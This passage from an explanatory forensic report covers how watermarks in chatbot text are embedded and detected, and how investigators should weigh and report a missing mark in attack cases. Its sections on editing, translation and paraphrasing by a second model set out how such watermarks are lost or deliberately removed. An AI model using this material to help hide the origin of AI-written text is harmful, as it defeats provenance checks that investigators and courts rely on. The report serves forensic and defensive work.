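OpenAI's watermark leaves the choice of each token partly to chance. If the key fully determined each choice, as in Aaronson's scheme, the model would tend to give the same answer to the same question. Xiang Li, the textGrain co-author, told Desmarais that entropy is like "a kind of money" and that the method controls how much of it the watermark uses.

For each new token, the software does the following:

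1. The key and the preceding tokens sort the vocabulary into blocks. They also fill a table with random-looking numbers, with one row for each block and several columns.
2. The software calculates a separate set of block probabilities for each column, favoring blocks with high numbers in that column. Averaged over the columns, every block must keep the probability that the model gave it. The key may also use up no more than a fixed share of the token's entropy, and this share is the budget.
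3. The key selects one column. The software draws a block from that column's probabilities with fresh randomness, and then draws a token within the block in proportion to the model's own probabilities.

For example, two equally likely words, "overcast" and "grey", might fall in different blocks of a table with two columns. If the budget is half the entropy, "overcast" can have a probability of about 89% in one column and 11% in the other. Its average probability across the columns is still 50%, and the key affects which word appears but doesn't determine it. If both words fall in the same block, the key doesn't affect which one appears.

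The detector looks up the number for each token's block in the selected column and turns it into a score. This score averages 1 for unmarked text and tends to be higher for marked text. The detector then adds up the scores.

The budget is a share of the available entropy, so a token with no entropy has a budget of zero. A larger budget would make the mark easier to find in a technical text, but it would also make the answers less varied. It would not help mark words that the model has to write.

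Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee compared how well textGrain and Aaronson's scheme work as text becomes more predictable, using the chance that the next token isn't the model's most likely choice. In unedited text, the number of these less likely tokens only has to grow steadily with length for Aaronson's watermark to be detectable in the long run. For textGrain, it has to grow faster than the square root of the length.

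In one of Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's examples, text becomes more predictable as it gets longer, so 1,000 tokens would contain about 10 surprises and a million tokens about 100. Both counts are below the square roots of the lengths, which are about 32 and 1,000. No test can reliably find textGrain's mark in such text, however long it gets, but a randomized version of Aaronson's scheme that uses the same amount of entropy remains detectable. The amount of entropy therefore doesn't explain the failure, which the two researchers trace to the fixed number of columns in the table.

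The theorem suggests that textGrain probably loses more detectability than Aaronson's scheme when there is little freedom of wording. It doesn't show that textGrain is undetectable in protocols, because length alone doesn't make a real protocol more predictable.

### The same watermark on other models

Detection rates also depend on the model and on how the provider runs it, so a rate measured on one model is poor evidence about another. Researchers at Meta built their own version of textGrain and tested it on Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model than those behind ChatGPT. They used everyday questions from ELI5, the collection that also supplied OpenAI's psychology questions. Sander and colleagues report that it detected 89% of 200-token answers at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Under the square-root model, this would be about 98% at OpenAI's false-positive rate of 1%, compared with the 80% that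 OpenAI measured. The small model may be less sure of its next word, or Meta may have used a larger entropy budget.

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model, can make a detector miss much more watermarked text. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them and replaces the first one it rejects. In Meta's experiments, about a third of the tokens were replacements. In earlier methods, these tokens either lose the watermark or carry it under a different key. Detection fell from 89% to 67% for textGrain and from 89% to 50% for SynthID-Text. With the procedure that OpenAI designed for speculative decoding, textGrain's detection rate was 84%, but generation was less efficient.

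A laboratory can't tell from a text whether the provider used speculative decoding. Control samples from the same product will reflect it, as long as the provider still runs the product the same way.

Mistral published its own watermark on 2 December 2026, the day of the EU deadline. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detecting 91% to 95% of 256-token outputs at a false-positive target of 0.1%, ahead of comparable versions of SynthID-Text, textGrain and Meta's TextSeal2. The published method is a better reason to ask Mistral for a test than its signature on the Code, though it doesn't prove that Mistral's chatbot uses the watermark. OpenAI, Meta and Mistral each found their own method at least as good as the rivals they tested, so small differences between these results deserve little weight.

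### Factual text, code and better detectors

Google has said since 2024 that SynthID-Text works less well on answers to factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, because the software has fewer chances to vary the wording without making the answer less accurate. Claude's watermark has the same limit because it uses the same method. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) describes it as acting on "low-stakes" choices between words, which do not include the choice of a boiling point or the name of a reagent.

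One test on code is more encouraging. Bakshi and colleagues' detector did worse on Python than on news, but the Python test used a stricter false-positive rate. Under the square-root model, its detection rates of 92% and 84% for code from two models would be about 98% and 96% at the 1% false-positive rate used for news, so most of the gap may come from the threshold. However, both models are old and small. A model that is better at programming probably has fewer plausible choices for each line, which would leave less room for a watermark.

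Low entropy is common even outside technical writing. A poster by Calmon and coauthors reports that a single token has a probability above one half in more than 90% of the probability lists that language models produce. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) presents watermarks designed for such lists. Their inventors looked for the scores that would give the detector the largest average gap between marked and unmarked text in the worst case, when the model has as little freedom as the design allows.

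SimplexWater scores each token 0 or 1, as a single round of SynthID-Text does. It uses a code from communications engineering that gives any two tokens different scores for slightly more than half of the key's possible values. According to the poster, no other watermark with 0-or-1 scores can do better in the worst case. So even with the best such design, a choice between two words gives no signal almost half the time. HeavyWater uses scores that are occasionally very large, which strengthens the signal further. Both designs get more signal from a given choice, but they still need text in which more than one word could come next.

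Better detectors can help with text that a provider has already marked. A token that the model had no real choice about adds random variation to the total score but no signal, so a detector can improve by giving it less weight. Suppose a detector would catch 80% of 200-token texts if every token offered a useful choice, but only every second token does. A detector that counts all tokens equally then catches 23% of the texts, while one that knows which tokens to ignore catches 47%. In practice, the detector has to estimate which tokens to ignore using a language model, usually without the original prompt, so the gain is likely to be smaller.

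On the same TextSeal text, Mistral's new detector, TextOrca, found more of the marked answers than Meta's official detector did. For textGrain, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that the miss rate of the detector in OpenAI's technical report falls more slowly than it could as the text gets longer, and they propose a better test that uses the same token scores. So if a case stays open, it is worth asking the provider to retest an old exhibit when it improves its detector.

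### From a cake recipe to a protocol

A language model's freedom to choose words can vary within one page, as in a recipe for lemon cake. After "Preheat the", the next word will almost certainly be "oven", and after "1 teaspoon vanilla", it will probably be "extract". The recipe also largely fixes the quantities, such as "3 eggs". The model has a little freedom to change the order of the ingredients or write "mix" instead of "stir".

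A recipe might end with a note that the cake tastes better on the second day, once the syrup has soaked in. The model could have written "keeps improving overnight" or "is best left until tomorrow" instead, and either choice would have changed the words that followed. A sentence like this can carry a much stronger watermark than a line of ingredients of the same length.

Suppose a recipe has 400 tokens: 240 in the ingredients and steps, with a quarter of the ordinary signal per token, and 160 in the explanations, with the full signal. In the square-root model, a detector finds the watermark 55% of the time when it tests the whole recipe and 69% of the time when it tests only the explanations. Leaving out more than half of the text improves the test because that part adds mostly noise. The laboratory must choose this division before it sees any results, for the same reason as with divisions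 by author.

Repetition weakens the mark further. If ten steps begin with the same few words, the key produces the same numbers each time. Sander and colleagues explain that detectors therefore count each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once. Some watermarking schemes also leave a token unmarked when the tokens before it have already occurred in the text. A table or checklist can be several pages long and still contain little that the detector can use.

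Attack materials differ in the same way. A list of supplies, an inventory or a numbered protocol is mostly names, quantities and fixed steps, so d will usually be low. Planning notes, draft statements and explanations of why a step matters leave the model more choice of wording. If a suspect's chat history contains both a protocol and a long answer explaining it, the explanation is the better text to test.

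How often a detector misses a watermark depends on the task as well as the subject. When someone asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in their notes, the model has little freedom to change the words, so the result is mostly the person's own writing. A detector could easily miss the watermark in the corrected version, even if the notes were chatty and several pages long.

### What a test on protocols would have to measure

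The detection rates reported here for the detectors from OpenAI, Meta, and Bakshi and colleagues come from psychology and mathematics, everyday questions, news and code, and none come from laboratory protocols. Mathematics is probably the best substitute, but a protocol contains more ordinary prose than a proof and more fixed names than an essay, so the true rate for protocols could be higher or lower than the rate for mathematics.

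A useful test would have each provider's current models write harmless procedures, such as teaching experiments or instructions for calibrating a scale, through the products that people use. It would report detection rates at several lengths, from about 100 to 1,600 tokens, and separately for lists, steps and explanations. Measuring a rate near 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 passages for each combination. The test would also need enough human-written protocols to check the false-positive rate, since stock phrases might affect it.

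An average detection rate would not be enough, because some protocols explain every step while others are little more than a list. The test should also report the entropy of each passage and how the detection rate changes with entropy. A provider could then estimate the entropy of the recovered text under the model the suspect may have used, and look up the detection rate for passages of similar entropy and length. If that rate is only a few percent, the laboratory can report that the text is unsuitable for a watermark test without running the detector.

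## Editing, translation and rewriting by a second model

The detection rates so far apply to text that nobody changed after the model wrote it. But people correct, shorten, translate and retell what a chatbot gives them, and the laboratory may receive only the changed version. Each change lowers d, often by more than you would expect from the number of altered words.

### Why one new word spoils several scores

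Changing a word does the same damage as the scanning errors described earlier, because each token's score also depends on the tokens before it (the previous four in Google's published experiments). Suppose a watermarked model wrote "The weather today was cold and grey, so we stayed at home", and someone changes "grey" to "gloomy". The scores for "gloomy", the comma, "so", "we" and "stayed" become random, and the scores match the key again from "at" onward.

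Sander and colleagues estimate that, if the changes fall at random, about (1 − e)ᴸ⁺¹ of the scores survive, where e is the share of tokens that changed and L is the number of preceding tokens each score depends on. With four preceding tokens, 59% of the scores survive when one token in ten changes, and 24% when one in four does.

Real changes are rarely spread so evenly. Rewriting one 40-token sentence in a 400-token text spoils about 44 scores, while 40 separate corrections can spoil up to 200. Moving a paragraph spoils only a few scores at each join, because each score depends on nearby tokens and not on position in the document. If a suspect reworked only one section of a plan, the other sections are still worth testing separately.

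A watermark can avoid the knock-on damage by ignoring the preceding tokens. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2024) describes a design that favors the same secret list of tokens throughout. In the earlier scheme it builds on, the list depends on the preceding token, so each change spoils two scores. With a fixed list, each change spoils only one, which makes the new design provably twice as robust to edits. The drawback is that the watermark favors the same tokens in every text, so outsiders who collect enough watermarked text can more easily work out the list.

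### Measured losses from editing

OpenAI tested its watermark, textGrain, on 400-token English passages that answered everyday questions. Southern reports that the detector found the watermark in about 92% of the unedited passages. The rate fell to 66% when the testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

In the square-root model from the previous section, these rates mean that the signal fell to about 73% and then 37% of its original strength. These figures are close to the 66% and 32% of scores that would survive if each score depended on three preceding tokens. A passage with a quarter of its words replaced would need to be about seven times as long, or nearly 3,000 tokens, to regain the original detection rate.

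In theory, length can make up for editing. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee model an edited text as one in which only some tokens still depend on the key. If that share stays fixed as the text gets longer, and the model keeps some freedom of wording, the best test's miss rate falls exponentially with length. This helps with a long manual, but investigators can't lengthen a two-page protocol.

Edits by a person may also weaken the watermark more than the same number of random edits. In a technical text, people can't easily reword names and quantities, so they change the connecting phrases and explanations. Most of the watermark is in those parts, because the model also had a choice of words there.

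Sander and colleagues at Meta used their own version of textGrain to measure how random word substitutions affect detection in 200-token answers from a smaller model. The table gives their detection rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is stricter than OpenAI's 1%.

| Watermark | Unedited | 10% of words replaced | 20% of words replaced | Rewritten by a second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
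| textGrain, Meta's version | 91% | 63% | 24% | 5% |
| TextSeal | 82% | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| TextSeal2 | 92% | 64% | 27% | 6% |

The three watermarks become harder to detect in much the same way, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI's design. The table leaves out SynthID-Text, the method behind Gemini's and Claude's watermarks. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) reports that its detection accuracy drops sharply even after light paraphrasing or translation.

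No outside tests of OpenAI's own detector have appeared yet. Thickstun at Cornell and a group at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Bratislava told Desmarais in November 2026 that they had just gained access. The Bratislava group plans to test different subjects, languages and text lengths.

In future, a detector might estimate how heavily someone edited a text. Sander and colleagues combined six keys whose scores depend on between two and ten preceding tokens. Edits destroy the signal of the long-range keys first, so the detector can estimate the edit rate from the pattern of losses. Across 1,000 answers with 12% of tokens replaced, the estimate was 11.7%, but for single answers the typical estimate was only about 6%. The design also made the mark more fragile, and detection at that edit rate fell from 58% to 33%. Even a better version would be of little use on a text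 with no detectable mark, because the estimate relies on the signal that remains.

### Translation

A translation replaces nearly every token. Names, numbers and formulas may stay the same, but the model had little choice about them, so they carried almost no signal. A German translation of a marked English protocol should therefore test like unmarked text. Translating it back into English doesn't restore the mark, because the translator makes a new choice of English words.

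If a recovered protocol reads like a translation, investigators should look for the original-language version. An accomplice may have it, or it may be in a chat history or an earlier email. If they find only the translation, d for the first model is close to 0, however long the document is.

Some researchers are trying to attach part of the mark to a text's meaning, which survives translation better than its wording does. The 2025 study of SynthID-Text proposes a hybrid watermark of this kind. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced one. Anthropic lists translation among the reasons text from Claude may have no detectable mark.

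### What remains after a second model rewrites the text

When a second model rewords a passage, it samples its own tokens without using the first model's watermark key, so most of the first watermark disappears. Researchers often call this laundering, although people also ask for rewording because they want a shorter or clearer text.

Some of the watermark can remain because a rewritten text usually keeps a few phrases from the original. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) found that an early watermark was still detectable after paraphrasing, whether by people or by other models. After thorough paraphrasing by people, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

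Kirchenbauer's team reported that with 200 tokens, a paraphrased marked text would score above an unmarked one more than 85% of the time. The 3% to 6% in Meta's table is the share of texts that passed a very strict threshold, so the results for rewriting by a model are closer than they look. If the scores follow a bell curve, both correspond to detecting roughly one in five marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate. A trace of the watermark often survives, but in a text of a page or less it is usually too weak to report.

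In another 2023 paper, *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues found that paraphrasing defeated several kinds of detector, including a watermark detector. They proposed that the provider search its stored outputs for text with a similar meaning. With a database of 15 million outputs, this method detected 80% to 97% of the paraphrased texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written ones. When investigators suspect rewording, searching the provider's logs could therefore be much more useful than another watermark test, as long as the provider kept the records and is allowed to search them.

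In a 2024 statement quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, OpenAI said its earlier watermark held up less well against some changes, including rewording by another model. OpenAI also claimed that the watermark survived paraphrase, but it gave no detection rates, so the claim is weak evidence that today's watermark does. In the 2026 test, replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms was enough to hide most of the marks.

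### Whether a better watermark could survive

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no watermark can withstand every attempt to remove it while preserving the quality of the text. Their proof needs two assumptions about the person removing the mark:

- They can tell whether a changed version is still as good an answer as the original.
- They can make small changes that often preserve quality, and a manageable number of these changes can lead to almost any other good answer.

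If both hold, the final text depends very little on the starting text. It is close to a random pick from all good answers, so a detector that rarely flags unmarked text will rarely flag it. The argument applies to any watermark design. The person doesn't need the key or a model as capable as the one that wrote the original.

The first assumption is doubtful for some weapons protocols, because someone who needed an AI to write one may be unable to tell whether a changed version would still work. The second is doubtful when only a few wordings are correct, but such a text could hardly carry a watermark anyway. For an ordinary letter or plan, both assumptions seem reasonable, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

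The proof shows that a determined person could remove a watermark, which is a good reason not to treat any watermark as permanent. It gives no estimate of how many people try, so it can't be used to set d in a particular case.

### How often people leave the text alone

Watermark developers reply that a mark can be useful without surviving every change. Anthropic says its mark stays in copied and pasted text and may survive some editing. OpenAI's figures partly support this, since its detector still found two thirds of the marks after one word in ten had changed. If many users copy answers unchanged, a detector could identify a good share of marked text.

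There is no public figure for how many users change AI text in these ways. The share probably depends on the document. Someone who wants to follow a protocol has a reason to copy it exactly, because a careless change could ruin it. A statement for an audience is more likely to go through several drafts.

Investigators can still see how much this uncertainty matters. In the earlier invented example, only provider A's detector was run, and the probability of AI authorship was 50% before the test. The next table applies that example to a 400-token text and compares two guesses about what people do with provider A's text. Both use OpenAI's detection rates of 92% for unchanged text and 66% for lightly edited text, and an assumed rate of 20% for text that a second model has reworded.

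| Copied unchanged | Lightly edited | Reworded by a second model | d | Probability of AI authorship after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 70% | 42% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 48% | 45% |

The difference is only three percentage points because the test was already weak evidence. It would matter more if the laboratory had covered nearly all the likely sources and was about to conclude that no AI wrote the text.

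If the investigators know what happened to the document, they can replace these guesses with a measurement. The laboratory can process its harmless marked controls in the same way, such as with the same translation service or spelling correction, and count how many marks the detector still finds. If nobody knows, reporting a range for d is better than using the rate for unchanged text.

### Which model a positive result points to

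If the second model's provider watermarks its text, the reworded version carries that watermark. Suppose someone in Britain gets a plan from ChatGPT, which adds no watermark there by default, and asks Claude to tidy it up. Anthropic's detector may well find a watermark in the result. That would show that Claude chose much of the wording, but not that it came up with the plan.

If Claude instead writes the plan and the British ChatGPT account rewords it, both companies' detectors will probably find no watermark, even though two AI models worked on the text.

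So when investigators estimate u for each source, they should ask which model last chose the words. A positive result may also reflect only part of how the text was written. Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil* reports that OpenAI says its mark can mean an OpenAI system generated or processed some of a text, and that it doesn't measure the human contribution. Interviewed by 樊 (2026) for *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, Xiang Li, who helped develop textGrain, similarly describes the watermark as a lead for tracing a text's source.

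After a positive result, the natural next step is to look at what the user gave the model. If the suspect pasted an existing plan into Claude and asked for corrections, the chat history may contain the uncorrected version, which the laboratory can test separately for other providers' watermarks. That earlier plan may be another model's answer, a published text or the suspect's own draft.

### Ordinary ways to lose a mark

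Many people remove a watermark without knowing it exists, because they change the text for practical reasons. One person might summarize a long answer, and another might translate instructions for the rest of a group. A third might change American spellings to British ones, convert the quantities to metric units and turn the paragraphs into a checklist. Each person's changes can leave too little of the watermark for a detector to find.

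Copying a long answer into a notebook word for word doesn't remove its watermark, and someone can still test the text by carefully typing it out. But people taking notes usually shorten sentences and use their own words, which removes the watermark.

Sometimes none of the model's text ends up in the document. A person might spend weeks asking a chatbot about chemistry and later write a protocol from memory. That protocol is human writing, even if the AI helped a great deal.

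### Why a missing mark does not show concealment

A missing watermark is evidence of deliberate removal only if a mark is more likely to be missing after deliberate removal than after innocent handling. An investigator who already suspects AI may be tempted to conclude that the suspect removed the mark without checking whether this is true.

Suppose account records show that a suspect in Germany received a watermarked 400-token passage from ChatGPT, and a recovered document covers the same points but tests negative for the watermark. If the suspect copied the passage unchanged, the chance of a negative result is about 8%, based on OpenAI's figures. If the suspect had it reworded to hide its origin, or summarized it for an accomplice, the chance might be 90% in either case.

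The negative result is therefore about 11 times as likely if the wording changed as if it didn't, which is good evidence that someone changed it. But it doesn't show whether they did so to hide the source or to write a summary, because a negative result is equally likely either way. Even the evidence of a change depends on knowing that the passage was originally watermarked. Without the account records, we couldn't rule out that the document was a person's own work.

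It would also be unfair to treat a positive result as proof of AI use and a negative one as proof of hidden AI use. Text written without AI has no watermark, so under that rule no test result could clear someone who had never used AI.

Investigators need separate evidence of concealment, such as a message in which the suspect explains why the text must not look like a chatbot wrote it. Saved drafts are weaker evidence. They can show that someone replaced word after word without changing the meaning, but students and office workers also do this to avoid accusations of plagiarism.

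## Three worked cases and how to report the result

Failing to detect a watermark can be strong evidence in one investigation and useless in another. In each of the three invented cases below, investigators think there is a 50% chance that an AI wrote a recovered text, and then a detector finds no watermark.

The table shows where each input comes from. The tested share is the chance, if an AI wrote the text, that its source watermarked it and the laboratory ran that source's detector. Multiplying this share by the detection rate gives s, the chance of finding a watermark if an AI wrote the text.

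| Input | Unknown tool | One known service | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI authorship before the test | 50% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) |
| Tested share | 35% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 0% (assumed) |
| Detection rate | 50% (assumed) | 95% (OpenAI's test on psychology answers) | Irrelevant |
| False-positive rate | 1% (assumed) | 1% (OpenAI's target) | 1% (assumed) |
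| s | 0.175 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Probability of AI authorship after the test | 45% | 5% | 50% |

### A short procedure from an unknown tool

Police in Britain find a procedure of about 430 tokens, or just over 300 words, on a USB stick. They have no chat history or account to connect it to. If an AI wrote it, they estimate a 35% chance that it came from a provider that watermarks its text and whose detector the laboratory could run. The other 65% covers open-weight models, providers that refused access, and ChatGPT, which doesn't watermark text in Britain by default.

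The 50% detection rate is a reasonable guess. The square-root model gives this rate for a text of this length if technical wording halves the signal per token.

If an AI wrote 100 such texts, only about 18 would test positive, so a negative result lowers the probability of AI authorship only from 50% to 45%. Even if the detector never missed a mark, a negative result would lower the probability only to 39%, because the test doesn't cover most of the possible sources.

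### Prose from one known service

Investigators in Germany recover a 400-token statement of the attackers' reasons. The suspect prepared it on an office computer that blocked every chatbot except ChatGPT. The investigators assume that if an AI wrote the statement, it was ChatGPT, that ChatGPT was already watermarking this user's text, and that nobody changed the wording afterwards.

A negative result then has a 5% probability if ChatGPT wrote the statement and a 99% probability if a person did. If both were equally likely before the test, the probability that ChatGPT wrote it is now 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.99), or about 5%.

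If someone replaced a quarter of the words with synonyms, OpenAI's tests suggest a detection rate of 17%. The calculation becomes 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.99), and the probability is about 46%. The same result from the same detector now provides almost no evidence.

### A model on the suspect's own computer

Examiners find an open-weight model on a laptop that had been offline for months. They conclude that if an AI wrote the protocol saved on it, it was this model, run with software that adds no watermark.

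Now 99% of texts test negative whoever wrote them, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of AI authorship stays at 50%. Finding the model may well have raised suspicion of AI use, but the 50% already includes that, so counting it again after the test would be a mistake.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time, except in one row, which changes two. All the probabilities are still calculated from a starting probability of 50% and a 1% false-positive rate.

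| Case | Change | s | Probability of AI authorship after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown tool | Detection rate of 20% | 0.07 | 48% |
| Unknown tool | Detection rate of 80% | 0.28 | 42% |
| Unknown tool | Tested share of 60% | 0.30 | 41% |
| Unknown tool | Tested share of 60% and detection rate of 80% | 0.48 | 34% |
| One known service | One word in ten changed (detection rate 66%) | 0.66 | 26% |
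| One known service | Wording as constrained as in mathematics (detection rate 60%) | 0.60 | 29% |
| One known service | One-in-ten chance that the AI text came from an unmarked source | 0.86 | 13% |
| Local model | A detector that never misses | 0 | 50% |
| Local model | One-in-five chance that the AI text came from the known service | 0.19 | 45% |

When the tool is unknown, the final probability depends more on the prior than on the test. A missing watermark lowers a prior of 20% to 17% and a prior of 80% to 77%, so investigators who disagreed before the test will still disagree after it.

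When investigators know of one AI service, the result depends most on editing, then on how sure they are that there was no other service. Suppose they learn that the suspect also had a phone, and they estimate a one-in-ten chance of an unmarked chatbot there. The probability of AI authorship after the test rises from 5% to 13%, and the phone accounts for about two thirds of that 13%. Searching the phone would be a better use of time than running a second watermark test.

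Even for the known service, raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 5%, with the detection rate fixed, leaves the answer at about 5%.

### How officials learned of AI use in two explosions

In two explosions in 2025, officials learned about the attackers' AI use from records of their chats.

Six days after Matthew Livelsberger blew up the Cybertruck in Las Vegas, police described what he had asked ChatGPT, including questions about targets, ammunition and fireworks laws. Fortune (2025) reported that police had reviewed these queries while his laptop, phone and watch were still being examined. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* adds that investigators had yet to recover information from all three devices. The local television station KTNV carried a statement from OpenAI that it was working with law enforcement.

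Livelsberger also left notes about his reasons. ChatGPT had no watermark in January 2025, so every watermark detector would have returned a negative result on those notes even if ChatGPT had written them.

The second attacker, Guy Edward Bartkus, died when he detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The U.S. Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites "records from an AI chat application" as showing that Bartkus researched explosives in January, three days before his alleged supplier, Daniel Park, came to stay with him. The department did not name the application.

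These records are good evidence that Bartkus asked an AI for help, but not that the attack depended on the answers. Almost four months passed between the questions and the bombing. Prosecutors also alleged that Park and Bartkus ran experiments together during the visit. According to the complaint, as reported in OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025), Park first bought an explosive precursor in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT launched. No court tested any of this, because Park died in custody the month he was arrested, as the Seattle station KIRO 7 reported.

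Prosecutors have since begun seeking such records from AI companies by warrant. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) reports that the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data came in *U.S. v. Hoehner*, a case in Maine. Diggs, a former US attorney, expects many more such warrants. The case concerned child abuse material, but investigators could use the same kind of warrant after an attack.

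The warrant sought information about one ChatGPT user, and investigators already had evidence linking that user to the crime. Stanford CIS (2025), an internet law center, contrasts this with a "reverse" warrant, which asks a company to find every user who typed certain words. Critics argue that reverse warrants violate the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. So investigators who have only an anonymous protocol may find it much harder to get a provider's logs than those who already have a suspect's account.

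### What records, devices and interviews can settle

Provider records contain the user's questions, so unlike a watermark test, they can show that an AI helped even when a person wrote every recovered document. They also remain useful when the text has been heavily edited.

Suppose the German investigators learn that someone changed a quarter of the words in the statement, so the probability of AI authorship after the watermark test is 46%. They then get the records of the suspect's ChatGPT account. They assume a 90% chance that the records would contain an earlier version of the statement if ChatGPT wrote it. They find none, and the probability falls to 8%.

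This figure holds only if the two negative results are independent. If people who edit their text also tend to delete their chats, the true figure is higher. The investigators should therefore ask the provider how long it keeps deleted conversations and whether any are missing.

Finding a matching answer would nearly settle who wrote the statement, unless the suspect had pasted in a finished text for correction.

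Examiners can use chat histories on a device in the same way, without the provider's help. For a local model, these may be the only record of what the model wrote. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the program on the offline laptop would have kept the relevant chat, and the examiners find no such chat. The probability of AI authorship then falls moderately, from 50% to 29%, whereas the watermark test left it at 50%.

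A downloaded model on its own is weaker evidence, because many people try such models out of curiosity. The download date can still rule the model out. If the suspect emailed the protocol in October and first downloaded the model in November, that model did not generate the protocol. If the program saved the prompt, settings and random seed, an examiner may be able to reproduce the text by running the model again. Different hardware or a different software version can prevent an exact match, so a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the text came from somewhere else.

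Interviews can fill gaps that no file covers, such as which device someone borrowed. They are less reliable than records, since a suspect may deny using AI or exaggerate its role to seem less responsible. The Academy of Experts' *AI Watermarking and Expert Evidence* recommends asking expert witnesses whose reports carry a watermark precisely how they used AI, instead of whether they did. That question is also useful for suspects, because investigators can check the service, date and task a suspect names. Neither Livelsberger nor Bartkus survived to be questioned, which made the chat records more important.

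If time is short, the order of work should depend on the case. An account in the suspect's name is a reason to request records immediately, before the provider deletes them. A watermark test can usually wait because the exhibit won't change, but arranging access to the detector may take time.

### Reporting the finding, not the verdict

A laboratory should report how probable its result is under each explanation, and leave the probability of AI authorship to the investigators or the court. This is the central rule of the *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes.

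The two probabilities are easy to confuse. In the ChatGPT case, there is a 5% chance of a negative result if ChatGPT wrote the statement. After a negative result, the chance that ChatGPT wrote it is also 5%, but only because the investigators began with an estimate of 50%. If other evidence had led them to begin at 90%, the same result would leave a 31% chance. The laboratory can defend the first figure with its control samples, but the second also depends on evidence that the laboratory may never have seen.

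The table puts a sound sentence beside an unsound one for each case.

| Case | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown tool | "We found none of the watermarks we could test for. This is about 1.2 times as probable if a person wrote the procedure as if an AI did, so it gives almost no help." | "The detector found no watermark, so a person wrote the procedure." |
| One known service | "The negative result is about 20 times as probable if a person wrote the statement as if ChatGPT wrote it and nobody changed it." | "There is a 95% chance that a person wrote the statement." |
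| Local model | "The model on the laptop adds no watermark, so a test cannot help decide whether it wrote the protocol." | "The negative result is consistent with human authorship." |

The last unsound sentence is true, but it misleads because the result is equally consistent with AI authorship. ENFSI asks for at least two competing explanations partly to prevent this.

ENFSI also gives an example scale for putting likelihood ratios into words. A ratio of 1 gives no assistance, 2 to 10 is weak support, and 10 to 100 is moderate support. A ratio below 1 is inverted, so 0.05 becomes 20 in favor of the other explanation. The negative result on the unedited ChatGPT statement is therefore moderate support for a human writer. The ratio of 1.2 for the unknown tool is below the range for weak support, so calling it "weak support for human authorship" would overstate it.

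The same word can stand for different ratios on different scales, so a report should always include the number. SWGDAM, a US working group on DNA analysis, tells laboratories that add a verbal description to use SWGDAM's scale. Researchers have not settled which format lay readers understand best, which is another reason to explain the number in a full sentence.

### Choosing the explanations before the test

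The likelihood ratio of 20 compares only two possible authors, a person and ChatGPT. If a laboratory tests for one provider's watermark and then reports on "AI authorship", it has assumed, without saying so, that no other model could have written the text.

A watermark examiner may understand detection rates well but know nothing about the suspect's habits. So the simplest solution is for the examiner to give a ratio for each provider whose detector the laboratory ran, and for the investigators to supply the probability of each source. If the laboratory has to give one ratio for all AI sources, it should state the share it assigned to each source and who chose those shares.

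ENFSI advises examiners to write down the possible results and their probabilities before they begin. For a watermark test, this would take perhaps half a page. It prevents anyone from deciding after seeing the result that the detector was bound to succeed or had no chance. If the estimate shows that a test is unlikely to help, the laboratory should tell whoever requested it. In the local-model case, doing so would avoid an unnecessary test.

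The explanations should also match the question before the court. If the question is whether ChatGPT helped plan the attack, a ratio about who wrote one document could mislead. ENFSI gives a similar example with DNA, in which a large ratio can show whose DNA is on a suspect's hands, but the dispute is about how it got there. The watermark report should state that it does not address help with planning.

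Sometimes nobody can defend a number for the detection rate, for example because the provider allowed only one test and no control samples. ENFSI says that an examiner who can't assign a likelihood ratio can't evaluate the finding. The laboratory can still report which detector it ran and the result, and state that it can't say how strong the evidence is. It shouldn't leave the test out, since a negative result is also a finding.

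### Giving a range and the reason for it

If the ratio depends heavily on a single uncertain assumption, a range is less misleading than one figure. The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* gives model sentences for both, and its example of a range is a finding that provides "between 10 to 100 times more support" for one explanation. For the ChatGPT statement, the ratio would range from 1.2, if someone changed a quarter of the words, to 20, if nobody changed any.

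Such a wide range is of little use unless readers know what causes it. A full statement for the court might read:

> We tested the 400-token statement with OpenAI's detector, which found no watermark. We compared two explanations, that ChatGPT wrote the statement and that a person did. If nobody changed the wording afterwards, a statement written by a person is about 20 times as likely to give this result as one written by ChatGPT. If someone replaced a quarter of the words, it is only about 1.2 times as likely, so the result barely helps to distinguish the two explanations. We have no evidence about whether the wording was changed. Both figures assume that ChatGPT was watermarking this user's text at the time. We did not consider other AI models, or whether ChatGPT gave the suspect advice. New information about the suspect's devices or earlier drafts could change this assessment.

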